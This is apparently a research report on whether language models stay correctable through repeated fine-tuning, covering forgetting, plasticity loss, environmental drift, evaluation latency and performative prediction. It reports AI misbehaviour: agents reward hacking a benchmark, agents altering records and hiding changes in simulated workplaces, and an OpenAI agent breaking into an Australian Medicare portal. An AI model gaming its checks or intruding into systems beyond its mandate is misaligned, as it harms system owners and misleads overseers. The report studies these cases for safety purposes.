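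Agents that search for corrections can also reward hack. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods, most often by resubmitting an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts.

Their approach depends on failures that a benchmark can already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vaguer tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated research on such tasks could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, and developers would then be confident in a model they had failed to correct.

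### How much of deployment must training cover?

A correction reduces the mismatch in deployment only if the training data cover the situations that occur there, or if developers have good evidence that the behaviour generalises to the rest. The cost of leaving a gap depends on how often the model meets the uncovered situations. If training covers a share c of them, the overall failure rate is

c × (failure rate where covered) + (1 − c) × (failure rate elsewhere)

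Suppose 90% of a model's work is chat, where training has reduced failures to 0.1%, and 10% is agentic, where it still fails 7% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.09% + 0.7% = 0.79%. Further training that affected only chat could not bring it below 0.7%. If agentic tasks then grew to half of the model's work, the overall rate would rise to 3.55%, although the model had not changed.

Collecting feedback from live use helps with this, because the data come from the tasks that customers bring. It still provides few examples of rare situations and none of future uses, so developers must rely on generalisation for some of a model's behaviour. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) separates the assumption that good behaviour carries over to new situations from the assumption that it carries over to new scaffolds, the software that connects a model to tools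 and lets it act. The paper describes the second assumption as neglected and notes that nobody knows how much a plain model and an agent generally differ.

Developers can test whether a correction carries over by leaving whole kinds of task out of training and seeing how the model handles them. However, if a model can tell training from use, its good behaviour in training is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. New tests can also reveal problems that the old ones missed. After the progress on blackmail, researchers writing on Anthropic's research blog tested AI agents in a broad range of simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a change to a program and mislabelling a transcript.

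## Does a model stay correctable after many rounds?

Later training, most of which will be about something else, can undo even a correction that carries over to every important situation. Over many rounds, dispositions that developers had trained away may return, and the model may lose others that they wanted to keep. The network may also lose plasticity, so that it learns less from each new correction.

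These effects can look alike in a model's behavior. If a model stops refusing dangerous requests after a round of training on medical questions, it may have reverted to how it behaved before its safety training, or it may have lost the tendency to refuse and now behave in a new way. Comparing it with the model from before the safety training can help show which happened.

### Do old dispositions return?

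Developers first pretrain a language model to predict a huge amount of text, then align it, or train it to behave well, on far fewer examples. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this difference in the amount of data makes alignment easy to undo. They call a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour "elasticity".

They treat a model as a way of compressing data. If a model gives the next token a probability of p, an efficient code can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes 3. Lowering the training loss therefore means compressing the text better. A model of limited size that has to compress several data sets at once saves the most bits by fitting the largest one.

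Ji and colleagues consider a model that is pretrained, aligned on a much smaller dataset, and later fine-tuned on a still smaller one. They prove that as the fine-tuning dataset grows, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens faster than its fit to the pretraining data, by a factor of roughly the pretraining dataset's size divided by the alignment dataset's size. If the pretraining dataset were 1,000 times as large as the alignment dataset, the fit to the alignment data would worsen on the order of 1,000 times as fast. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where a pull stretches the weaker spring more.

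However, the theorem describes a model fitted to all three data sets together, whereas developers normally train on them one after another. It also assumes that response frequencies follow a Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues call its main theoretical limitation. The case for elasticity in real models therefore depends on their experiments.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on a data set in three equal parts and saved a checkpoint after each. Each checkpoint then answered new prompts. For "forward alignment", the researchers trained an earlier checkpoint on a later one's answers, and for "inverse alignment" they trained a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers. Inverse alignment had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models, three data sets and three pairs of checkpoints. The gap was sometimes large (0.167 against 0.235)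 and sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721).

The losses don't establish Ji and colleagues' conclusion that training a model back to an earlier checkpoint is easier than training it forward to a later one. Every text has a minimum loss that depends on how predictable it is, and the two directions use different texts. If the earlier checkpoint's answers had a minimum of 0.15 and the later one's had 0.22, inverse alignment would end at a lower loss even if training changed the model equally in both directions. Counting the training steps each checkpoint needs to match the other's behaviour would be a fairer test. All three checkpoints had already been fine-tuned, so none of these runs tested a return to the pretrained model.

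Ji and colleagues' second experiment measured behaviour. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones, and did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster after a few unsafe or negative examples and ended up lower. The fall then levelled off. The researchers call this pattern rebound, and found it was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

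Starting higher gives a model further to fall, but would not by itself make it end up lower, so this result is better evidence for elasticity than the training losses are. However, the bad examples directly taught the opposite of the good ones, while the next round in iterated training will more often teach something unrelated.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested that case by fine-tuning three aligned models on four harmless data sets, one after another: general instructions, grade-school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over the four stages and three random seeds. In a separate experiment, the rates before any fine-tuning were 2.1% for the Qwen2.5 model and 3.2% for the LLaMA model.

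| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random subset of the examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty towards the aligned model | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Examples with moderate gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and O-LoRA makes each task's weight changes at right angles to earlier ones. Bach and colleagues' own method, in the last row, computes the size of the gradient for each example and trains only on the 20% of each batch whose gradients are closest to the median size. It worked best on all three models, but training on a random subset also helped, so some of the gain probably comes from training on less data. The method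 takes 51% more computation.

Bach and colleagues tested whether the models were going back to their pretrained behaviour by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 on 3,000 general instructions. When they chose the examples with the largest gradients, the model ended closer to its pretrained version (a KL divergence of 0.14, versus 0.18 for moderate gradients) and further from its aligned version (0.25 versus 0.17). This fits the idea of elasticity, but it could partly reflect a change of style, because the examples with large gradients tended to have very short answers, whereas aligned models write long ones.

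### Why new training erases old abilities

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. In Bach and colleagues' experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions cut the Qwen3 model's mathematics score by 32.5 points, while fine-tuning with their selected examples cut it by 2.5.

Training on a new task can damage performance on an old one because the tasks share weights. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y. Its answer on an old task is x, which should be 4, and its answer on a new task is x + y, which should be 10. It starts at x = 4 and y = 0. Raising y to 6 would solve the new task without changing the old answer. But the new task's loss, (x + y − 10)², has the same slope for both weights, so gradient descent raises them equally and stops at x = 7 and y = 3. The old answer is now off by 3, and nothing in the new data penalises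 that error.

A new task usually has many solutions, and some disturb a model's old abilities less than others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that on-policy reinforcement learning tends to find the less disruptive ones. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers. They tried dozens of settings for each method and tested the resulting models on six unrelated benchmarks. As the models got better at the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old abilities, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning lost a good deal, especially after training on mathematics.

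To find out why, they gave a small network a task with many correct solutions. It could answer a handwritten even digit with any even digit, and an odd one with any odd digit. Suppose that for an even digit the network answers "4" 30% of the time, "2" 19%, "0" 1%, and some odd digit 50%. Reinforcing its correct answers in proportion to how often it gives them doubles their probabilities to 60%, 38% and 2%. Demonstrations in which the answer is always "0" are just as correct, but imitating them makes that answer 100 times as likely. The KL divergence from the original network is about 4.6 (ln 100) after imitation and about 0.7 (ln 2) after reinforcement.

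In this task, KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about a second task, recognising clothes. In the language models it explained 71%. Both figures use the divergence averaged over the original model's answers, which predicted forgetting slightly better than averaging over the new model's. Shenfeld and colleagues then wrote demonstrations for the digit task that kept the divergence as small as possible, and a network that imitated them forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the training data pull the model from its old answers. Reinforcement learning keeps the model close to them because it learns from the model's own answers.

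In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) independently found a similar difference in models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. The losses are averages over the tasks the model did not train on, including two safety tests. A negative loss means a slight improvement.

| Trained on | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
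|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most cases, which again suggests that on-policy data, rather than the penalty, protect old abilities. The data need not be perfectly fresh. Supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data and trained on the correct ones.

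But Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. In one comparison, a model trained to imitate its own original answers changed less than one trained to imitate a stronger model's answers, yet its performance on other tasks fell more (34.6 points against 28.9). In a simulation, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new target was far from anything the policy already did.

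Later studies support both the advantage and this limit. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that robot-control models forgot little when they learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning, but a great deal when they learned by supervised fine-tuning. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) used recent tasks that were unfamiliar to the base model, and found that both methods caused catastrophic forgetting. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Lou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that answers with identical rewards can differ widely in their distance from the previous policy, and that this distance correlates strongly with forgetting. Rewarding only correctness therefore doesn't favour the answers that would disturb the model least.

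Reinforcement learning thus seems to protect old abilities best when the model is already close to the right behaviour. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that a 3-billion-parameter model kept more of its internal circuits intact with reinforcement learning but learned the new task more slowly. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) points out that a model that forgets little may still be worse than one trained on all the tasks together, because it may have learned the later tasks less well.

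### When a network stops learning

Loss of plasticity is a separate problem from forgetting, because a network can retain everything it learned and still be slow to learn anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave the standard demonstration in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They paired up the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 images, tested it on 200 others and moved on to a new pair. They never retested it on old tasks, so forgetting could not lower its score.

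The networks got up to 88% of answers right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear model, which has no hidden layers. Dohare and colleagues tried many step sizes, network designs and training algorithms, but these mostly affected only how soon the decline began.

Many of the networks' units, the small parts that each combine several inputs into one number, had become inactive. A common kind of unit outputs zero whenever its combined input is negative. If that happens for every example, the slope for its incoming weights is also zero, so gradient descent can't reactivate it. Other units had become near copies of one another, and the weights had grown large.

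The problem also affected reinforcement learning. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant to walk using PPO, which developers also use for RLHF, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The ant did well until the first change, then got worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, its performance collapsed after improving for about 3 million steps, and after 20 million it failed every attempt.

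Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few of the least useful units during training. It rates a unit's usefulness as the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent updates. A reset unit gets random incoming weights, so it can learn something new, and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it doesn't affect the network's answers. The algorithm then protects it from another reset for a while. In one experiment, it replaced about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn through 5,000 image tasks.

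These networks were small, and 2,000 tasks is a lot. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated this cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, a copy of the model trained on Vietnamese, a ninth language, to test how quickly it could still learn.

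Training on other languages at first helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The smallest two got worse right after the first cycle, and an 83-million-parameter model only after the seventh. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline was roughly

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. With the unrounded exponent, the formula predicts a decline after 360 blocks (1.8 trillion tokens) for a model with 1 billion parameters and after about 1,800 blocks (9 trillion tokens) for one with 7 billion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier work by other researchers, in which 1-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2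 trillion tokens of pretraining, while 7-billion-parameter models showed no consistent decline at 2 trillion.

At Composer's pace of one round every five hours, 1,800 rounds would take about a year. But the blocks in this study were stretches of pretraining, and fine-tuning changes the weights in smaller steps. Chen and colleagues trained their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with a step size 200 times smaller than the one Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used for their largest model. The decline was slight compared with the collapse on ImageNet. Three of the models showed a similar decline on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so a model may lose some plasticity in pretraining, before its developers collect any feedback.

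The study therefore gives little reason to expect a large model to become untrainable after a few dozen rounds of fine-tuning, but it doesn't rule out a loss of trainability after thousands. Earlier tests on models with more than a billion parameters covered only eight tasks, which Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues think may be too few to reveal the problem. Wolf and colleagues' stalled RLHF runs don't show whether the models had become untrainable, because a policy whose answers have become too similar may still be able to learn from demonstrations.

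### What the remedies cost

The most direct way to prevent forgetting is replay, or mixing old examples into the new training data. In the example with two weights, adding the old task brings the model to x = 4 and y = 6, which solves both tasks. But if the environment has changed so that the old task now requires an answer of 7, replay would move the model back to the outdated answer of 4, while training without replay happened to end at 7. Replaying old feedback also reinforces any mistakes in it, unless developers find and relabel them.

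Replay also takes more computing each round. If every round adds the same amount of data and developers train on all of it each time, 100 rounds take as much computing as 5,050 rounds on new data alone. A fixed-size sample of old examples takes less but will include few rare situations. Replay doesn't preserve plasticity either. In another of Dohare and colleagues' experiments, a network learned 100 image classes, five at a time, and always kept the data for the earlier ones. It ended up 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100.

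Regularisation adds a penalty to the loss and needs no old examples during the new round. Elastic weight consolidation and KL penalties keep a model near its earlier weights or answers, although neither helped the LLaMA model much in Bach and colleagues' tests. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes a stricter method, which freezes the weights that earlier tasks use and trains new tasks on the rest. This uses up the network's capacity. All these methods also make unwanted dispositions harder to change, and frozen weights can't be corrected until developers unfreeze them.

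Penalising large weights is meant to keep the network plastic, or able to keep learning. It worked well on the ImageNet tasks, but it made the simulated ant's weights so small that the ant could not settle on a good way of walking. For language models, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite evidence that a stronger penalty improves plasticity but raises pretraining loss.

Resetting little-used units takes little computing and leaves most of the network unchanged. But a unit that matters only in rare situations, such as an unusual kind of dangerous request, may look useless in an average over recent data, so resets could erase a disposition that developers need. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggested resets as a possible remedy for language models but did not test this.

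Developers can also go back to an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o and as Wolf and colleagues did in their most reliable RLHF runs. They then have to redo the useful corrections made since that checkpoint, and any fault already in it comes back.

Retraining from scratch also removes any loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues call retraining the most common way to take in a substantial amount of new data, but for a large language model it can cost millions of dollars each time. The new network can also relearn the same bad dispositions if they came from the old data.

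## How far does training fall behind a changing environment?

Feedback reflects the environment at the time developers collect it. If the environment keeps changing, even a model that learns as readily as ever will be somewhat out of date when an update goes live. How far it lags depends on how fast the environment changes, how much each update corrects, how noisy the feedback is, and how long an update takes to reach users.

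### Chasing a moving target

Let a single number x describe a model's behaviour, and let the best value of x rise by v at every step. At each step, developers get an estimate of the best value, with a random error of variance σ², and their update closes a fraction η of the gap they see. If the true gap is e, one step changes it to

(1 − η)e + v − η × (random error)

The random errors average zero, so the average gap e stops growing when each update removes as much of it as the environment's change adds, or ηe = v. The steady lag is therefore v/η. A model whose updates each close a tenth of the gap stays ten steps of change behind. If each update also takes k steps to go live, the best value moves by kv in the meantime, and the lag becomes v/η + kv.

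A larger η reduces the lag but copies more of the random error into the model. This adds a variance s², which settles where s² = (1 − η)²s² + η²σ². The solution is s² = ησ²/(2 − η), or about ησ²/2 when η is small. Without latency, the average squared error is then roughly

v²/η² + ησ²/2

which is lowest at η = (4v²/σ²)^(1/3). The table uses v = 0.01, σ = 1 and the exact noise term.

| η | Lag | Squared lag | Noise | Total squared error |
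|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.0000 | 0.0050 | 1.0050 |
| 0.074 | 0.135 | 0.0183 | 0.0384 | 0.0567 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.0004 | 0.3333 | 0.3337 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 1.0000 | 1.0001 |

Closing the whole gap every time is about as bad as closing 1% of it, because the model then copies each noisy estimate exactly. The best η still leaves a squared error of about ¾ησ², which is proportional to v^(2/3)σ^(4/3), so some error remains as long as the target moves and the feedback is noisy. Eight times as many independent judgments per step would cut σ² to an eighth and the smallest achievable squared error to about a quarter. Latency is harder to compensate for. With a latency of k = 100, kv is 1, so the squared error exceeds 1 whatever η the developers choose.

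Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, prove a version for models with many weights and strongly convex losses. Up to a constant factor, their limit on the squared error after t steps is

(1 − μη)^t × (starting error) + ησ²/μ + (Δ/μη)²

μ measures how sharply the loss curves, and Δ is how far the best weights move per step. The first term describes recovery from a bad start, such as after an abrupt change in the environment. In the one-number model, a sudden gap halves in about 9 steps at η = 0.074 and 69 steps at η = 0.01. Cutler and colleagues show that developers can reach the lowest steady error sooner by starting with large steps and shrinking them in stages.

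### Regret against a moving comparison

The regret bound behind Christiano's argument compares the learner with one fixed model, which is a weak standard when the environment changes. Suppose the best value of x is 0 for the first half of T rounds and 1 for the second half, and the loss is the squared distance between x and that value. The best fixed value is 0.5, which loses 0.25 every round. A learner that always chose 0.5 would have no regret by this standard, but it would lose T/4 more than a model that switched from 0 to 1 halfway.

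Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, use the stricter comparison. Dynamic regret is

Σ f_t(w_t) − Σ min_w f_t(w)

so the comparison uses the best weights for each separate round. They measure how much the environment changes by its total variation V. To compute V, take the largest change in the loss from one round to the next, at any setting of the weights, and add these changes up over all rounds. A single jump and a long series of small changes can have the same V.

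The table gives the slowest growth in regret that any method can guarantee, ignoring constant factors.

| Loss | Feedback | Fixed environment | Changing environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | Noisy slope | √T | V^(1/3)T^(2/3) |
| Strongly convex | Noisy slope | log T | √(VT) |
| Strongly convex | Noisy loss | √T | V^(1/3)T^(2/3) |

User ratings are most like the last row, because a thumbs-down indicates that a reply was bad but not which change would improve it.

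The exponents come from choosing how much of the past to use. If a learner starts afresh every m rounds and the losses are convex, its regret against the best fixed model in each stretch is about √m, or T/√m over all T/m stretches. The fixed model also falls behind within a stretch. If the losses vary by V_j over stretch j, the best weights for one round are at most 2V_j worse on any other round than that round's own best weights. This adds at most 2mV over all the stretches. Increasing m reduces the first total but raises the second. They balance at m ≈ (T/V)^(2/3), which gives regret of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3). With strongly convex losses and noisy slopes, log m replaces √m, and the same calculation gives √(VT), apart from a logarithm.

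Dividing by T gives an average regret of (V/T)^(1/3) or (V/T)^(1/2), which shrinks to zero only if V grows more slowly than T. If the losses change by 0.001 per round, the average stays near 0.1 in the first case and 0.03 in the second, however long the model runs. Besbes and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this, because the learner needs several rounds of noisy feedback to locate the best weights, and by then they have changed again. Even when change slows down, the average regret can fall slowly. If V grows like √T, the average for convex losses falls as T^(−1/6), so a million times as many rounds reduces it only tenfold.

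A steady drift causes less error than the worst case these rates allow for. In the tracking model, V is roughly proportional to vT, so the strongly convex rate with noisy slopes would allow an average error of order √v. The actual error is of order v^(2/3), which is smaller when v is small.

The best m depends on V, which developers don't know in advance. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) describes a method for noisy-loss feedback that adapts without requiring V. All these results assume convex losses, so for neural networks they offer guidance on the trade-off but no guarantees.

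### How language models go out of date

Web text changes enough from year to year to affect language models. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, took three large collections of web text and trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of each collection. They compared each model's loss on other years with that of a model trained on the test year. The extra loss grew steadily with the number of years between training and test, and grew faster when the test text was newer than the training text, as it always is in deployment.

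Some of this drift reflects changes in data collection rather than in the world. The largest yearly change in all three collections came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive they draw on, widened its coverage. Performance also does not always fall on newer material. Thomas and colleagues tested two GPT-5.6 models on dated questions and found that, as the questions became more recent, the models grew less accurate at predicting scientific citations but more accurate at answering questions about news articles.

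The loss is clearest for facts newer than the training data. In *RAG or Learning?* (2026), a Llama 3.1 model with a December 2023 cutoff, answering from memory, scored about 46% on historical questions but only 1% to 11% on three sets of contemporary ones.

### Continue training or start again?

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested whether regular updates can replace retraining from scratch, using 114 monthly web crawls from May 2013 to July 2024. They pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on the first month and then updated it on each later month. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, roughly one every two years, on all the months available at the time. The table gives the loss on unseen web pages relative to the last of these seven models, where lower is better.

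| Method | Training tokens | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly updates, new data only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Monthly updates, half old data | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Monthly updates, equal shares of all months | 440 billion | −0.003 | 0.050 | 0.166 |
| From scratch every two years | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

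Models updated on half old and half new data, with step sizes that shrank over the years, did as well as the from-scratch models on text from earlier months and better on current text, using 2.6 times less computation. The method that gave each month an equal share of the training data also used shrinking steps, but it did worse on current text because by the hundredth month only 1% of its data was new.

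Monthly updates have an advantage partly because a model retrained every two years is out of date most of the time. In Li and colleagues' smaller runs, a model trained from scratch on the same number of tokens was still better than the updated model of the same date. The last from-scratch model also scored slightly higher on a set of 22 standard tests, with 50.6 against 50.1 for the best updated model.

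These runs showed a trade-off similar to the one between lag and noise. The best peak step size for the monthly updates was one-thirtieth of that used in the initial training. Larger steps made the model worse on every measure. With smaller steps, it retained more from the old months but learned less about the current one.

The best speed also depends on the subject. Without the shrinking steps, training on half old data instead of only new data raised the relative loss on current documentation for PyTorch, a fast-changing programming library, from −0.002 to 0.032. The same change lowered the relative loss on mathematics questions from 0.030 to −0.008. A general-purpose model uses one set of weights for both subjects, so any single schedule will be too slow for some subjects and too fast for others.

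Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, updated six released models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using only web pages crawled after each model's cutoff. They tested the models on questions taken from daily news and scored them with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each possible answer equal weight. Scores rose by an average of 0.043 on events after the cutoff and 0.027 on earlier ones. The gain on earlier events probably comes from accidental replay of old pages, since 60–70% of the web addresses in a new crawl had appeared in earlier crawls.

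Performance levelled off within the first third of training, so Öncel and colleagues recommend short runs repeated at intervals. A carefully filtered set of 6 billion tokens did about as well as a broader one of 40 billion. One 7-billion-parameter model's score on new events rose by 0.09, but the smallest Llama model got slightly worse. Models that had already trained on more tokens per parameter tended to gain less, which fits the evidence that long training reduces plasticity.

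An update can also make some correct answers wrong even when overall accuracy rises. On true-or-false questions about new events, the update corrected 25.3% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers and made 13.1% wrong that had been right. Some of these changes may just be guesses that came out differently. The experiment covered a single update, so it can't show whether such losses accumulate over many.

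How often developers should update also depends on latency, the time they need to prepare a release. If they retrain every m months and latency is k months, the deployed model's newest data are on average k + m/2 months old. With a latency of three months, the average age is 15 months with retraining every two years, 3.5 months with monthly retraining, and just over 3 months with daily retraining. Once updates are frequent, developers can reduce this age much further only by shortening the latency.

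### Noticing the fault

Before a correction reaches users, somebody has to notice the fault, diagnose its cause, obtain correct labels, train the model, test it and release it. Cursor completes this cycle in about five hours, largely because users' reactions both reveal faults and provide the labels. When users don't notice a fault and it doesn't show up in any metric, detecting it can take longer than all the other stages combined.

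Suppose a fault occurs in one of every 100,000 sessions, and people recognise it in 1% of those cases. The first report then takes 10 million sessions on average, which is 10 days for a service with a million sessions a day and almost three years for one with 10,000.

In a real case, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of public models, and it had been researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then broke into the portal early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States). It then read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created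 a small test file.

| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has documented it internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security team sees the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The team confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, which fits the time difference. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

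OpenAI discovered the break-in only because it had begun a review after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. That review eventually covered billions of evaluation and training runs. The government's systems had also missed the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister wanted investigators to find out why. A training loop with five-hour rounds could complete about 260 rounds in 54 days, but none would have addressed the break-in because nobody had yet recorded it as a fault.

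ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI spent the next 29 days on what it described as "validating and investigating the facts". This delay mattered more to the agency than to the model's training, because OpenAI could have started correcting the model in August, but the agency couldn't secure its portal against a weakness it didn't know about. The email then went to a public inbox, where the security team found it almost 36 hours later. These accounts give no date for any retraining, so the case shows only how long it took to notice and report the fault, which is part of the full latency.

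Some faults are much easier to notice than others. Users recognised GPT-4o's flattery within days because it appeared in ordinary conversations. The portal break-in was harder to notice because it happened in an internal test, which no customers saw, and the agent's final answer may not have revealed how it got its data.

### Updates make old evaluations obsolete

Developers could also shorten latency by testing less. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that a safety evaluation describes only the version tested, so developers need a new evaluation after each update. If a model's weights changed continually during use, the evaluation would have a "half-life". In the essay's hypothetical example, users of a coding assistant push back when it refuses a request. Most of them have legitimate reasons,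 so the assistant gradually learns to give in, and its original refusal test no longer describes its behavior. The fine-tuning experiments by Bach and colleagues showed that harmless training data can have a similar effect.

Faster correction therefore leaves less time to test. If a thorough safety evaluation takes ten days and a new version goes live every five hours, developers will have released 48 more versions by the time they get the results. Holding each version back until its evaluation is finished adds ten days of latency, which raises the squared error in the tracking model from 0.057 to 0.094 (with one step per day and η = 0.074). Quick automated tests fit into a five-hour cycle, but they mostly catch faults that developers already know how to measure.

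An evaluation can also become outdated when the model stays the same, because the tasks change. Results from Thomas and colleagues suggest that this happens at least for tests of ability, although the Oxford essay treats the evaluation of a frozen model as valid until the next update. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with dated problems, they used a model's score from one month to predict its score in a later month. The error more than doubled as the gap between the two grew from 1 month to 12. Across 19 open models and 12 other data sets, the error was about a third lower when they predicted the next year's score from the latest year alone than from the average of all previous years.

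They also found that standard forecasting methods predicted monthly scores better than the latest score did. Developers could use such forecasts to schedule retraining before performance drops. But they can't learn from a forecast score what the right answers will be, so they would still have to wait for new data to train on.

The Oxford essay suggests requiring developers to re-evaluate a model once it has drifted a set distance from the version that evaluators tested. Comparing each update with the last fully evaluated version, rather than with the previous update, would catch small changes that add up. For example, if each of 50 updates raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.1 percentage points, every update might pass a comparison with the one before, although the total increase would be 5 points. However, a model that is tested continually and learns from its tests may learn to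 pass them without becoming safer.

Another suggestion is to monitor the internal mechanisms that produce refusals, which could take few enough resources to do after every update. According to the essay, researchers don't yet have mature methods for following such mechanisms through training.

Developers might prefer to release minor updates quickly and reserve long evaluations for those that affect safety, but they can't assume that an update is minor just because they meant it to be. Correcting how an agent uses a programming library's commands changes the same weights as correcting how it responds when a website denies it access, so both corrections may need a long evaluation. The Oxford essay therefore also proposes separating the parts of a model that learn from use from the parts that keep it safe.

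## What happens when the model changes the environment that retrains it?

In the last section's tracking model, the environment changed independently of what the developers released, but a release can also cause some of the change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends a small road to people leaving a concert. If enough drivers take it, the road becomes congested and the recommendation is wrong. An app retrained on that evening's traffic would send everyone down a different road next time, and that road would become congested too.

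Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts (*Performative Prediction*, 2021). Each retrained model then changes the data that the next one is trained on, and they worked out when retraining settles on a model that fits the data it gives rise to.

### Stable points and optima

Their main tool is the distribution map, D(w), which gives the data that developers would collect after deploying a model with weights w. Developers don't know the whole map, but each release shows them one value of it. Perdomo and colleagues describe retraining as repeated risk minimisation:

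w_{t+1} = the weights with the lowest average loss on D(w_t)

A model is a stable point if retraining it on the data its deployment produces leaves it unchanged. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest average loss on the data that its own deployment produces. Developers can check for stability by comparing models on a single data set, but to check for optimality they would have to know how every other model would do after its own release.

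Whether retraining reaches a stable point depends on three numbers. The environment's sensitivity, ε, is the most the data distribution can shift when the weights move by one unit, where the shift is the average distance the data points would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. The loss is γ-strongly convex if it curves upward by at least γ everywhere, and β-jointly smooth if its slope changes by at most β when either the weights or the data move by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining converges to it at a linear rate, with each round multiplying the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ.

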